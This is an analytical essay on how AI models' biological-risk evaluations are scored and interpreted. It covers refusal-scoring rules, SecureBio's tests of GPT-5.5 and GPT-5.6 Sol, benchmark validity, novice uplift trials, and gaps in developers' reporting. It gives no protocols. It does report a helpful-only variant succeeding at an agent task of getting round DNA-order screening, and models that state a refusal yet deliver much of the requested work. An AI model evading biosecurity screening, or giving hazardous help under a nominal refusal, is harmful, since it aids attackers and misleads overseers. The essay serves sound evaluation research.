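Allowing several attempts raises the score if one success is enough. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails all four of four attempts is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so it succeeds at least once about 59% of the time. With 12 attempts, that rises to about 93%. Researchers call these scores pass@4 and pass@12, and the single-attempt score pass@1.

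Whether to score a model on a single attempt (pass@1) or give credit if any of several attempts is right (pass@k) depends on whether an attacker could tell a right answer from a wrong one. Someone writing a computer program can run it and try again, but someone following laboratory advice may need weeks to find out that it was wrong, so the single-attempt score is probably closer to the help they would get. OpenAI uses pass@4 for protein binding and pass@1 for DNA design, so the two percentages can't be compared directly.

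Repeating a test and taking the average, as SecureBio does, is different, because it makes the score steadier without raising it.

Small differences remain even when testers try to copy each other's settings. I could compare three pairs of GPT-5.2 scores from a rerun of LABBench2 on the UK government's evaluation software and from the nearest matching setup published by Laurent and colleagues. The scores in each pair differ by only 2 to 4 percentage points, which is within the tests' margin of error.

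### How to count a refusal

Testers need a rule for scoring refusals, because a refusal is neither right nor wrong. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, refuses 40 and gets 36 of the other 60 right, but could have answered 12 of the refused questions correctly.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count refusals as failures | 36 ÷ 100 | 36% |
| Leave refusals out | 36 ÷ 60 | 60% |
| Count refusals as successes | (36 + 40) ÷ 100 | 76% |
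| The model's real ability | (36 + 12) ÷ 100 | 48% |

None of the three rules gives the right figure. Counting refusals as failures understates the model's ability, because it could have answered some of the questions it refused. Leaving refusals out, which SecureBio calls refusal-corrected scoring, assumes that the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused. In this example, that would mean 24 right answers out of 40, when the model could get only 12. With a different set of questions, leaving refusals out could instead understate the model's ability, since a model may refuse questions it could easily answer.

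The first and third rules at least set limits on the model's real ability, which must lie between 36% and 76%. The range widens as a model refuses more questions. If a model refused 90% of a test and got 70% of the rest right, its real ability could be anywhere from 7% to 97%. The direct way to narrow the range is to put the refused questions to a helpful-only version of the model.

On OpenAI's 60-question test of laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.4 scored 65% with no adjustment and 83.8% when OpenAI counted refusals and evasive answers as correct. Leaving those answers out would give about 80% (65 ÷ 81.2). The expert baseline is also 80%, so the same set of answers puts the model below the experts, level with them or above them, depending on how refusals and evasive answers are scored. OpenAI reports both the unadjusted score and the most generous one to avoid underestimating the model, which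 is sensible when the purpose is to rule out danger.

The model that grades the answers can also refuse. In the LABBench2 rerun, it refused to grade some answers, and the testers left those out of the score. On one set of questions about scientific literature, the score covers 159 of the 168 answers.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers report different details even for the same test. As a result, readers often cannot tell which rule or settings a developer used.

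### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5

SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filters off. During that time, it ran its four question sets on the later checkpoint at the "xhigh" reasoning setting.

| Test | What it covers | Score | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Practical virology | 52.0% | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory methods | 56.2% | None |
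| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work with high-concern pathogens | 64.7% | 0.1% |
| World-Class Bio | Very rare expert knowledge | 53.2% | 4.9% |

The VCT score was the highest SecureBio had recorded, and because the model refused nothing, it is the same under every rule.

Refusals make the other comparisons harder. On the pathogen test, only GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered, but GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the test and Opus 4 refused more than 90%. Opus 4's result therefore rests on less than a tenth of the questions, probably those that looked least hazardous, and is weak evidence that it knows more than GPT-5.5. Opus 4 also came out ahead on the molecular biology test, where it refused more than half the questions.

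On World-Class Bio, the ranking of the models depends on whether refusals are left out or counted as failures. Three older OpenAI models each refused about 16% of the questions. SecureBio reports their scores with refusals left out, and multiplying those scores by 0.84 roughly estimates what they would be if refusals counted as failures. It is unclear which method produced GPT-5.5's score of 53.2%, so the table allows for both.

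| Model | Refusals left out | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 63.2% | About 53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.2% | About 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.2% | About 47% |
| GPT-5.5 (later checkpoint) | 53% to 56% | 51% to 53% |

GPT-5.5 scores lower than GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro when refusals are left out. If refusals count as failures, it beats GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 and roughly ties with GPT-5.2 Pro. Someone could use the same results to argue that OpenAI's models had become slightly worse at rare biology or slightly better.

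Another problem with the computer-based tasks was that some refusals contained the answer. In ABLE, a set of protein-design tasks, GPT-5.5 would decline a request, offer a safer alternative and then do work that met many of the original criteria. In every run of the planning task, the model stated that it was refusing, yet it still earned points.

SecureBio's refusal-corrected score for ABLE leaves out every run in which the model stated a refusal, even if it went on to do the work. For the planning task, that left no runs to score. The correction is reasonable for comparing models on runs where they attempted the task. But it is a poor guide to danger, because an attacker would benefit from the answer even if it came with a refusal. The score that counts whatever the model delivered is more informative about danger.

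SecureBio found the same thing in ABC-Bench, where agents work on tasks related to DNA synthesis. GPT-5.5 fully or partly refused in 23% of its attempts at one task, but usually submitted a partly correct answer anyway. SecureBio publishes one set of results that scores refusals as zero and another that excludes attempts with refusals.

### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol

For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio had access to a version representing the planned release and a helpful-only variant of it, again with the filters off. SecureBio could therefore compare the two to see how much the model's own refusals lowered its scores.

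The release version and the helpful-only variant differed most clearly on a task that tests whether an agent can get round the screening of DNA orders. The release version refused outright, while the helpful-only variant set a new record, succeeding in the large majority of attempts against one commercial screening program. SecureBio adds that the approach was already known and would be inconvenient for an attacker to use in practice. If SecureBio had tested only the release version and counted refusals as failures, it would have recorded a score of zero for a model that could usually do the task.

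Refusals mattered much less on ReproBAIT, in which an agent rebuilds a published biological AI tool from the paper that describes it. The release version recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average, and OpenAI reports 85% for the helpful-only variant. On the protein-design tasks, which fell in between, the release version had the best results so far on every task it attempted but refused the highest-level planning steps. A helpful-only version therefore seems to make the most difference on the tasks that look most dangerous, which is also where reliable scores matter most for safety decisions.

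SecureBio also ran its question sets with and without the Codex harness. Without it, the scores were about 54% on VCT, 60% on molecular biology and 68% on World-Class Bio. SecureBio's headline result for World-Class Bio is also 68%, in a chart that labels the model "GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex)".

SecureBio's summary gives no separate Codex scores for the other two tests, but OpenAI lists the strongest result from any configuration, which was 53.5% on VCT, 60.0% on molecular biology and 68.3% on World-Class Bio. These are almost the same as the scores without Codex, so the Codex harness evidently added little or nothing. That makes sense for tests in which the model reads a question and writes an answer, but the harness could still make a difference to a long task on a computer.

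GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5% in OpenAI's own virology run, about 2 points above SecureBio's figure. OpenAI used a slightly different set of questions, which could by itself explain a difference of that size.

### Two scores for GPT-5.5 on World-Class Bio

SecureBio's two assessments give different scores for GPT-5.5 on World-Class Bio. The first reported 53.2%. The second put GPT-5.6 Sol's 68% "about nine percentage points above" GPT-5.5, which implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI gives the exact figure as 59.7%. The 6.5-point difference equals about six of the test's 96 questions and is far larger than the 0.6-point margin SecureBio reported for variation between runs.

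Neither SecureBio's summary of the second assessment nor OpenAI's system cards for the two models explain the difference, and no explanation was found elsewhere. The most likely cause is a change of checkpoint, though nothing published confirms this. OpenAI wrote in April that SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the released version of GPT-5.5, and the higher score may come from that rerun.

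Other explanations look weaker. If the original 53.2% counted refusals as failures, excluding them would raise it to about 56%, which explains less than half of the difference. The Codex harness did not visibly change GPT-5.6 Sol's score on this test, so it probably did not add 6 points to GPT-5.5's. SecureBio grades the written answers against a list of required and forbidden points, and a change to that list or to the grader could also have moved the score.

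The choice of baseline changes how fast the models seem to be improving. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 8.6 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, if the correct score for GPT-5.5 is 59.7%, and 15.1 points higher if it is 53.2%.

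## What a high score says about real danger

A score can accurately measure how many questions a model can answer and still be a poor guide to how much the model could help an attacker. Keeping the questions private and choosing sensible test settings help make the score accurate, but they don't establish its validity, the degree to which it measures what people take it to measure.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* treats a VCT result as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, which it distinguishes from the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. But a company that cites a VCT score as a reason for stronger safeguards is drawing a conclusion about misuse that the score alone can't support.

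### From a score to a weapon

Suppose a model beats expert virologists on VCT. Anyone who concludes that it could help a novice build a biological weapon has to accept several further claims:

1. The score reflects what the model knows, and not leaked questions or an odd testing setup.
2. A model that does well on these questions can also solve problems in a real laboratory, where nobody has written out the possible answers.
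3. A novice can get that help out of the model, which means noticing that something has gone wrong, describing it properly and recognising a bad answer.
4. The novice has the hands-on skill to act on good advice.
5. The novice would have failed with search engines, textbooks and videos alone.
6. The novice can manage everything the test leaves out, including materials, a place to work, production and release, without attracting attention.

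Benchmarks provide evidence of what a model knows. Uplift trials test whether the model helps novices more than the internet does, and trials in a laboratory also test hands-on skill. Almost no public test covers the rest of what a real attack would require. "You can't test biology end to end," Steph Guerra of the think tank RAND says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, because nobody can let a test subject build a bioweapon. Even making the components to prove a point would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

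### Why a low score reassures more than a high score alarms

If a model scores low, the argument that it poses a real danger fails at an early step, because a model that can't troubleshoot a virology experiment on paper probably can't guide a beginner through a real one. A high score leaves the later steps of that argument unproven. The WMDP paper says much the same about its own test, and Ho and Berg call good results on benchmarks in general "highly ambiguous".

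A low score is reassuring only if the tester tried hard enough to bring out the model's ability and attackers need the skill that the test measures. A model could fail every virology question and still help attackers with planning or logistics.

To illustrate the asymmetry with invented numbers, suppose people initially think there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that 95% of dangerous models would beat the experts on some test. How much they learn from the result depends on what share of harmless models would also beat the experts.

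| Harmless models that beat the experts | Chance of danger after a high score | Chance of danger after a low score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 1% |
| 40% | 37% | 2% |
| 95% | 20% | 20% |

If 40% of harmless models score high, then out of 100 models, 19 of the 20 dangerous ones and 32 of the 80 harmless ones would score high. A high score therefore raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to 37% (19 of 51), while a low score lowers it to about 2% (1 of 49).

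When 95% of harmless models pass a test, the test is saturated, and neither a pass nor a fail is informative. Developers can no longer get reassurance from low scores, because models rarely score low, and high scores are no more alarming than before.

A high score would be alarming if the test were so hard that harmless models usually failed it, as in the 10% row. Nobody has found an easy way to build such a test for biology. When models still did far worse than PhD researchers at fixing faulty protocols, an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence predicted that companies would keep replacing each test that models beat with a slightly harder one. Models could then match experts on every available test while decision-makers still considered the evidence too weak to justify expensive precautions.

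One of the researchers behind the Active Site laboratory trial writes in a post for METR (2026) that companies could once cite models' below-expert scores to help rule out danger. Now that models outperform experts on most biology benchmarks, he considers benchmarks alone insufficient.

Unlike LAB-Bench and WMDP, VCT isn't strictly saturated. The latest models scored between 55% and 61% in May 2026, so its scores can still show which models are better. But it stopped being useful for ruling out danger in 2025, when models passed the expert average.

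### What it means to beat the experts

OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on VCT in 2025, compared with an average of 22.1% for expert virologists, and outperformed 94% of them. The scoring rule exaggerates the difference, so a score about twice as high doesn't mean o3 was about twice as good at virology.

VCT gives no credit for a partly correct answer. If every question listed five statements and mistakes on them were independent, someone who judged 74% of statements correctly would get 0.74⁵, or 22%, of questions right. Someone who judged 85% correctly would get 0.85⁵, or 44%. An improvement of 11 percentage points in judging statements would therefore double the score.

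The real questions vary in length. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which used VCT and several similar tests, gives a range of 4 to 10 statements per question. The table shows the accuracy per statement that would produce each VCT score if every question had the same number of statements.

| Who took the test | VCT score | With 4 statements | With 5 statements | With 10 statements |
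|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists | 22.1% | 69% | 74% | 86% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 81% | 85% | 92% |
| Early version of GPT-6.2 Astra | About 61% | 88% | 91% | 95% |

These figures are probably too high because real mistakes tend to cluster. A person who misunderstands an experiment is likely to misjudge several statements about it, but may still get other questions entirely right. Correcting for this would leave a similar pattern. o3 did better than the typical expert on these questions, but its lead looks much smaller when each statement is scored separately.

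The strict rule is reasonable because one piece of bad advice can ruin an experiment, but it also makes the experts' score sensitive to disagreement. If a virologist and the question's author differ over one borderline statement, the virologist gets no credit for the whole question. SecureBio's reviewers will have caught some of these cases, but part of the experts' 78% failure rate may still reflect differences of opinion. Images don't seem to explain the low score, because Beam's developer reports that experts averaged 21.1% on the text-only questions.

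According to Zhang and colleagues, the experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and help from colleagues. A virologist with a failed experiment would normally ask a colleague or run another experiment to narrow down the cause. The test fairly compares a model with one person working alone for up to half an hour, but it is weaker evidence of how the model compares with a working laboratory.

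Even so, VCT is the most informative of the common benchmarks. Ho and Berg rate it well above LAB-Bench and WMDP because its questions draw on practical know-how relevant to making an animal virus. They are generally sceptical of inferring uplift from multiple-choice questions, but they think that a model outscoring experts on VCT lends "special credibility" to the idea that it could help an amateur.

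### A trial in a real laboratory

The most direct public evidence comes from Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 recruits with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, who worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Earlier hands-on studies were short or involved ten people or fewer.

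The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety classifiers were off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models, but their only laboratory training was in safety. They had to work out which equipment and materials to use, and could try each task as often as they liked.

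The five tasks, all done with harmless materials, were pipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Together they imitate the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Cell culture, cloning and virus production were the core tasks, and Hong and colleagues registered in advance that their main measure would be how many people completed all three. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

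Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This shows no advantage from using models, but too few people succeeded to rule one out. The ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without them could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24, a large handicap, to 2.62, a large benefit.

The results for individual tasks look a little better for the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7% against 62.5%). The model group also finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues split the four tasks that followed pipetting into 22 smaller steps, and 21 of these were completed by more people in the model group than in the group without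 models.

Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. It suggests that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that the true multiplier is above 1, meaning that AI access helps, is about 86% under this model. They added this analysis after the fact because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had planned. It also isn't comparable with the 2.53× in Anthropic's acquisition trial, which came from grading written plans.

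The trial's designers expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to complete the core tasks, but the tasks proved much harder. At the actual success rates, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the model had no effect.

The result is still good evidence against a very large effect, at least for beginners using mid-2025 models for eight weeks. This surprised many specialists. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would succeed, and METR's post reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat afterwards. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly reports no significant advantage on the core tasks but a positive trend.

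### Bad advice or unskilled hands

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on skills a chatbot can't teach. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits this explanation because a video can show good technique. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Over the eight weeks, the model group's confidence in the models fell, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped.

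But some of the failures came from the models' bad advice rather than poor manual skill. Joe Torres, a senior author on the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models often produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied Cold War weapons programmes, points out in the same article that someone who needs a model's help won't know when its advice is bad.

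In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) used the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to try to separate the two explanations. They looked at the cloning task, in which participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection. This choice can be made entirely on a computer, so a good model should be able to help.

In the original analysis, 56 people in the model group had requested the right pieces and 12 of them made the correct product, which suggests a success rate of 21% at the bench. But many of the 56 had also requested several wrong pieces. The notebooks showed that only 33 people used the right pieces in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also used a suitable method. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the original rate.

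The 41% may be too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. And 17 of the 29 still failed with a workable plan, so practical skill remained a real obstacle. The reanalysis does change the outlook for newer models, because a better model can stop giving wrong answers even if it can't improve anyone's manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The newer models also handled poorly written prompts better. It is reasonable to guess that beginners would succeed more often with these models, but no published trial has tested this.

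### Much larger gains on written and computer tasks

Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, found a much larger effect in a study that involved no laboratory work. Their participants also had mid-2025 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. They worked on eight sets of difficult biology problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest set.

The study had two groups of novices. Ten people from backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 people with scientific training and some programming experience did long computer tasks, usually one each, either with or without models.

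On VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, above the expert average. On a test of practical work with dangerous pathogens, novices scored 10.4% with the internet and 41.3% with models, while experts scored 31.0%. Experts did better on a molecular biology test, scoring 32.5% against 25.3% for novices with models.

The headline result is that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) and is larger here than the ratio of the two accuracy rates. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of roughly three and a half times.

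All-or-nothing scoring does not explain the gain. Zhang and colleagues also measured how close each answer came to being completely right, and the people with models came closer on every multiple-choice test. The main weakness is that all the written and multiple-choice results rest on ten people. Although they answered many questions, the study is less informative about how much other novices would benefit than about the questions themselves. The participants also knew when they had a model, which could have affected their effort.

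On one of the eight sets, a long virology problem, people without models scored 58.2% and people with them scored 53.4%. The researchers think the models didn't help because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody needed to search for it. If so, part of the models' benefit on the other sets came from finding the right information quickly.

Models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, almost twice what novices scored with their help. So even on the benchmark itself, a model's score overstated what a beginner could achieve with it. Some participants apparently trusted the models too little, since those who deferred to them tended to do better. Deferring would help less where the model is wrong, as it often was in Active Site's cloning task.

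### How both results can be right

Part of the gap between the two studies' effects, 4.16 and 1.4, comes from a difference in units. The 4.16 is an odds ratio, while Active Site's 1.4 is a ratio of success rates. With a starting accuracy of 5%, the odds ratio converts to a ratio of success rates of about 3.6, with an interval from about 2.4 to 5.3. Active Site's interval goes up to 2.62, so the two intervals overlap slightly.

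The rest of the gap probably comes from differences between the tasks. In a VCT question, a virologist has already described the problem clearly and in the correct terms, so a novice can pass it straight to a model. In a laboratory, a novice may not notice that anything is wrong, or may describe it too vaguely for the model to help much. The novice then has to carry out the model's answer correctly without having done the procedure before.

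Together, the studies support the claim that mid-2025 models could give beginners knowledge they would not have found online, but they only weakly support the claim that beginners could turn this knowledge into laboratory results. Neither study had participants obtain their own materials or set up a workplace.

The Active Site trial could also have understated what attackers might achieve. A determined person could practise for longer than eight weeks, and METR's post notes that other people may build tools that make a model easier to use. In the trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph, which a model can often use to help diagnose a problem. But the trial also provided a fully equipped laboratory and split the work into separate, simplified tasks, which would make success easier than in reality. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

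### The sceptics' case

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) argues that research on AI and biological weapons has focused too heavily on access to information. Getting information is an early step between intending harm and releasing an agent. An attacker also needs materials, equipment, a suitable laboratory and training to work in it. The paper cites estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access.

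If someone has a 10% chance of working out what to do and a 1% chance of managing everything else, their overall chance of success is 0.1%. A model that raised the 10% to 40% would quadruple the overall chance, but only to 0.4%. Whether that is a serious increase depends on how many people would try and how much harm one success would cause, and no benchmark measures either.

Peppin and colleagues also reviewed the uplift studies available in 2024. RAND's study with 45 participants and OpenAI's with 100 both compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet, and neither found a statistically significant benefit. Anthropic had reported a "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without enough detail to judge it. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk, but left open whether later ones might.

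That conclusion about information now looks weaker, because Zhang and colleagues found a large and statistically clear benefit only a model generation or two later. The argument about the rest of the chain has held up better, and the Active Site trial is the best evidence for it so far.

Ho and Berg think sceptics may overstate the importance of hands-on skill, because virologists don't seem to rank it far above other obstacles, and because some practical know-how can be put into words. The trial gives them some support. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult for people without a mentor. Five people in that group completed all the core tasks without AI. Luca Righetti, another senior author, told Hindustan Times that nobody should dismiss the fact that any novices managed it. But those five worked in a supplied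 laboratory on simplified tasks, and most participants in both groups failed at cloning or at producing the virus.

The usual reply to the argument about laboratories and equipment is that many people already have access to them. This weakens the claim that needing them would stop every attacker, but it makes the rarity of attacks harder to explain. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine a year, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out, and very few biologists have ever attacked anyone. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University says in the same article that having the skills doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use them.

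Biological attacks may be rare for either of two reasons. Perhaps hardly anyone wants to carry one out, in which case a more capable model adds little danger. Or perhaps some people do, but almost none of them have the training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears the second, because a model could then supply the missing skill. The historical record can't show which explanation is right, since under either one, attacks would be rare in a world without capable AI.

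Most biosecurity evaluations cover designing and producing an agent. SecureBio's Jasper Götting told Transformer that the operational side of an attack is less well understood. A model might help with that side without this showing up in its VCT score.

The focus on novices may also miss people with more training. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects that someone with an advanced biology degree could gain more than a beginner. Anthropic found that PhD-level scientists worked faster and wrote better virology protocols with its Mythos and Opus models than with the internet, although every protocol still contained an error that would have made it fail. Testing trained scientists is probably more relevant for the newest models, whose developers are now asking whether they could substitute for rare experts.

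Ho and Berg found no strong evidence of danger from amateurs in 2025, mainly because the tests showed so little, though the limited results did make the danger plausible. The two uplift studies have since provided some of the missing evidence about novices, but only for mid-2025 models.

### No laboratory results yet for newer models

No laboratory trial with models released in 2026 appears to have been published. The large trial that the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* announced with the charity Sentinel Bio was probably the Active Site trial, since the design matches and Hong and colleagues list both the Forum and Sentinel Bio among their funders. In May 2026 Hindustan Times reported that Active Site planned to publish a follow-up later in the year. In November, Rodriguez and colleagues still treated trials with more advanced models as something for the future.

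The delay is hard to avoid. Setting up the first trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it ran. Money is less of an obstacle, according to METR's post, which puts the cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. The post proposes running a trial about every six months with several models at once. Companies could then use the results to check what their benchmark scores mean, and rely on benchmarks for releases between trials. Relying on benchmarks this way would be safe only if a company could still tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it can't do once anyone can download the model.

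Planned Obsolescence describes a more demanding trial, in which novices would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, including finding the method and buying the equipment. Each would get $50,000, a basic laboratory and about three months, and half of them could use AI. The essay suggests agreeing beforehand on what result would justify costly safeguards, but says it isn't obvious whether a 5% success rate should be enough.

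Even a clear result would leave the size of the danger open to argument. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a repeat of the Active Site trial found that AI multiplied success by five. They associated that result with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

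## What developers leave out of their reports

Readers can check a score for the problems described so far only if the developer publishes enough about how it got the number. Even one detail, such as the question format, can change how two models compare. For its April 2025 report on o3, OpenAI used a version of VCT in which each question has a single right answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggests that the new model was no better at practical virology. SecureBio later tested both models on the stricter select-all version, which it recommends, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

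OpenAI had named the format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. But *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* points out that readers may not notice a developer's choice of format or realise that an easier format can hide an improvement.

### What a reader needs to know

| Information | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Version of the test | Readers compare scores from an easy format and a hard one |
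| Number of questions or participants | They can't tell a real difference from luck |
| Grading rubric | They don't know what earned points, or whether a second grader would have agreed |
| Elicitation | They can't tell a weak model from a weak setup |
| Human baseline | They have nothing to compare a score of 60% with, or don't know who the "experts" were |
| Threshold | The developer can decide what counts as worrying after seeing the score |
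| Uncertainty | They treat a small gap as a finding |
| Runs not reported | They mistake the best or worst result for the usual one |

Most of this information takes little space to report. SecureBio stated in one sentence which of two checkpoints of a model it had tested, and at what thinking setting.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, turned a longer version of this list into a reporting standard. They work at METR, SecureBio, Stanford and the research institute GovAI, among other places, and they consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. STREAM's 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks cover the threat a test relates to, how its makers built and graded it, elicitation, the model's results, the human baseline and the developer's interpretation.

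A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. For half a point on thresholds, for example, the developer must state whether a score on the test is strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. For the full point, it must also give and justify the score ranges that would show this, and state whether it chose them before running the test. Under other criteria, a developer should disclose how long its staff had to think about the results before release, because staff had only hours or days on some past releases. It should also mention any serious disagreement about what the results meant.

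STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not the tests, so a company could get full marks for a badly designed test by describing it fully. The first version also offers only preliminary guidance on red-teaming and uplift trials, in an appendix. That is a large gap, because uplift trials are especially hard to interpret without details.

### The Claude Opus 4 acquisition trial

Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4, in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, shows how hard an uplift result can be to interpret. Participants averaged 25% with only the internet and 63% when they also had the model. Anthropic wrote that an uplift of 5× or more, "or raw uplift ≥ 0.8", would create significant additional risk, and that 2.8× or less would be acceptable.

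Ho and Berg noticed that the upper threshold, a fivefold uplift over a baseline of 25%, would require a score of 125%. If scores stop at 100%, even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4×, so no model could have reached the threshold. The threshold could make sense if the rubric allows scores above 100%, but Anthropic didn't publish the rubric or the range of possible scores.

Anthropic also did not define "raw uplift". It could mean the difference between the two groups' average scores. Ho and Berg suggest that it might mean that difference divided by the score of the group with the model. The table shows the score the group with the model would need under each reading.

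| Threshold | If the internet group scores 25% | If the internet group scores 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift of 2.8× | 70% | 56% |
| Uplift of 5× | 125% | 100% |
| Raw uplift of 0.8, as a difference | 105% | 100% |
| Raw uplift of 0.8, on Ho and Berg's formula | 125% | 100% |

Every version of the upper threshold is above 100% if the baseline is 25%, and exactly 100% if the baseline is 20%. Anthropic may therefore have expected the internet group to score about 20% and set the threshold so that only perfect plans would reach it. This is a guess, but it would explain why the card gives 5× and 0.8 side by side.

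The problem probably didn't affect the decision about Claude Opus 4, which depended on the lower threshold, because a score of 70% would have reached it. But the result also depends heavily on the internet group's score. If that group had averaged 35%, the same 63% would have been an uplift of only 1.8×, well within the acceptable range, even though the plans written with the model were just as good.

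Anthropic's description of the trial also doesn't explain what the "± 13%" on both averages measures. If the 13 points are the standard deviation among nine people, the 95% margin of error on each average is roughly 8 to 10 points, but if they are the standard error of the average, it is about 25 points.

Anthropic did disclose some weaknesses. Testers of Claude Sonnet 4 had an earlier version that was "likely less capable", so the measured uplift of 1.70× may be too low. Deloitte had also updated the rubric since the previous round of testing, so Anthropic gave a figure for Claude Sonnet 3.7 under the new rubric (1.53×) to let readers compare the models.

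Anthropic doesn't appear to have explained the scale since. It revised the card twice in 2025, first to add a footnote and fix formatting, then to correct the results of a coding test. In a separate account of its acquisition trials, Anthropic describes the rubric as "detailed" and the graders as biodefence experts. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* explains that the company's policy did not require new evaluations for that model, and that the tests it ran voluntarily were all automated.

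One later Anthropic card includes a virology uplift trial aimed at ASL-4, the next safety level, and another includes a trial on creative biology. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a virology trial with "mean fractional scores" that ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for people with the model. The word "fractional" suggests that scores in that trial stop at 1. If so, a fivefold uplift would again be impossible, but this trial differs from the earlier one and may have used a different scale.

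The Mythos trial also counted critical failures, the errors that would ruin a plan. People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, compared with 6.6 for people using Claude Opus 4.6. This count is easier to interpret than a multiple of the control group's score, and it shows that even the plans made with Mythos Preview averaged several of these errors.

### Misleading readers with true numbers

A developer can mislead readers by choosing which accurate results to publish. It usually has many to choose from, because it runs many tests on many checkpoints, often several times.

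Suppose a company tests five equally capable checkpoints. Each would average 50% over many runs, but single scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the highest of the five scores will be about 53.5% and the lowest about 46.5%. If the threshold for extra safeguards is 50%, the company could publish the lowest score to avoid them, or the highest to make the model look powerful. Readers could allow for this if they knew the published score was the highest or lowest of five.

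The Claude Opus 4 card shows why it matters to label which version of a model produced a score. Anthropic normally gives results for the final model, but on one of its two long virology tasks it gives the highest score that any checkpoint reached. Claude Sonnet 4's score on that task also includes some work by a helpful-only version, because the main model refused part of the task. Anthropic explains this in a note under the chart, without which readers would assume that Claude Opus 4's scores on the two tasks, 83% and 72%, both came from the released model.

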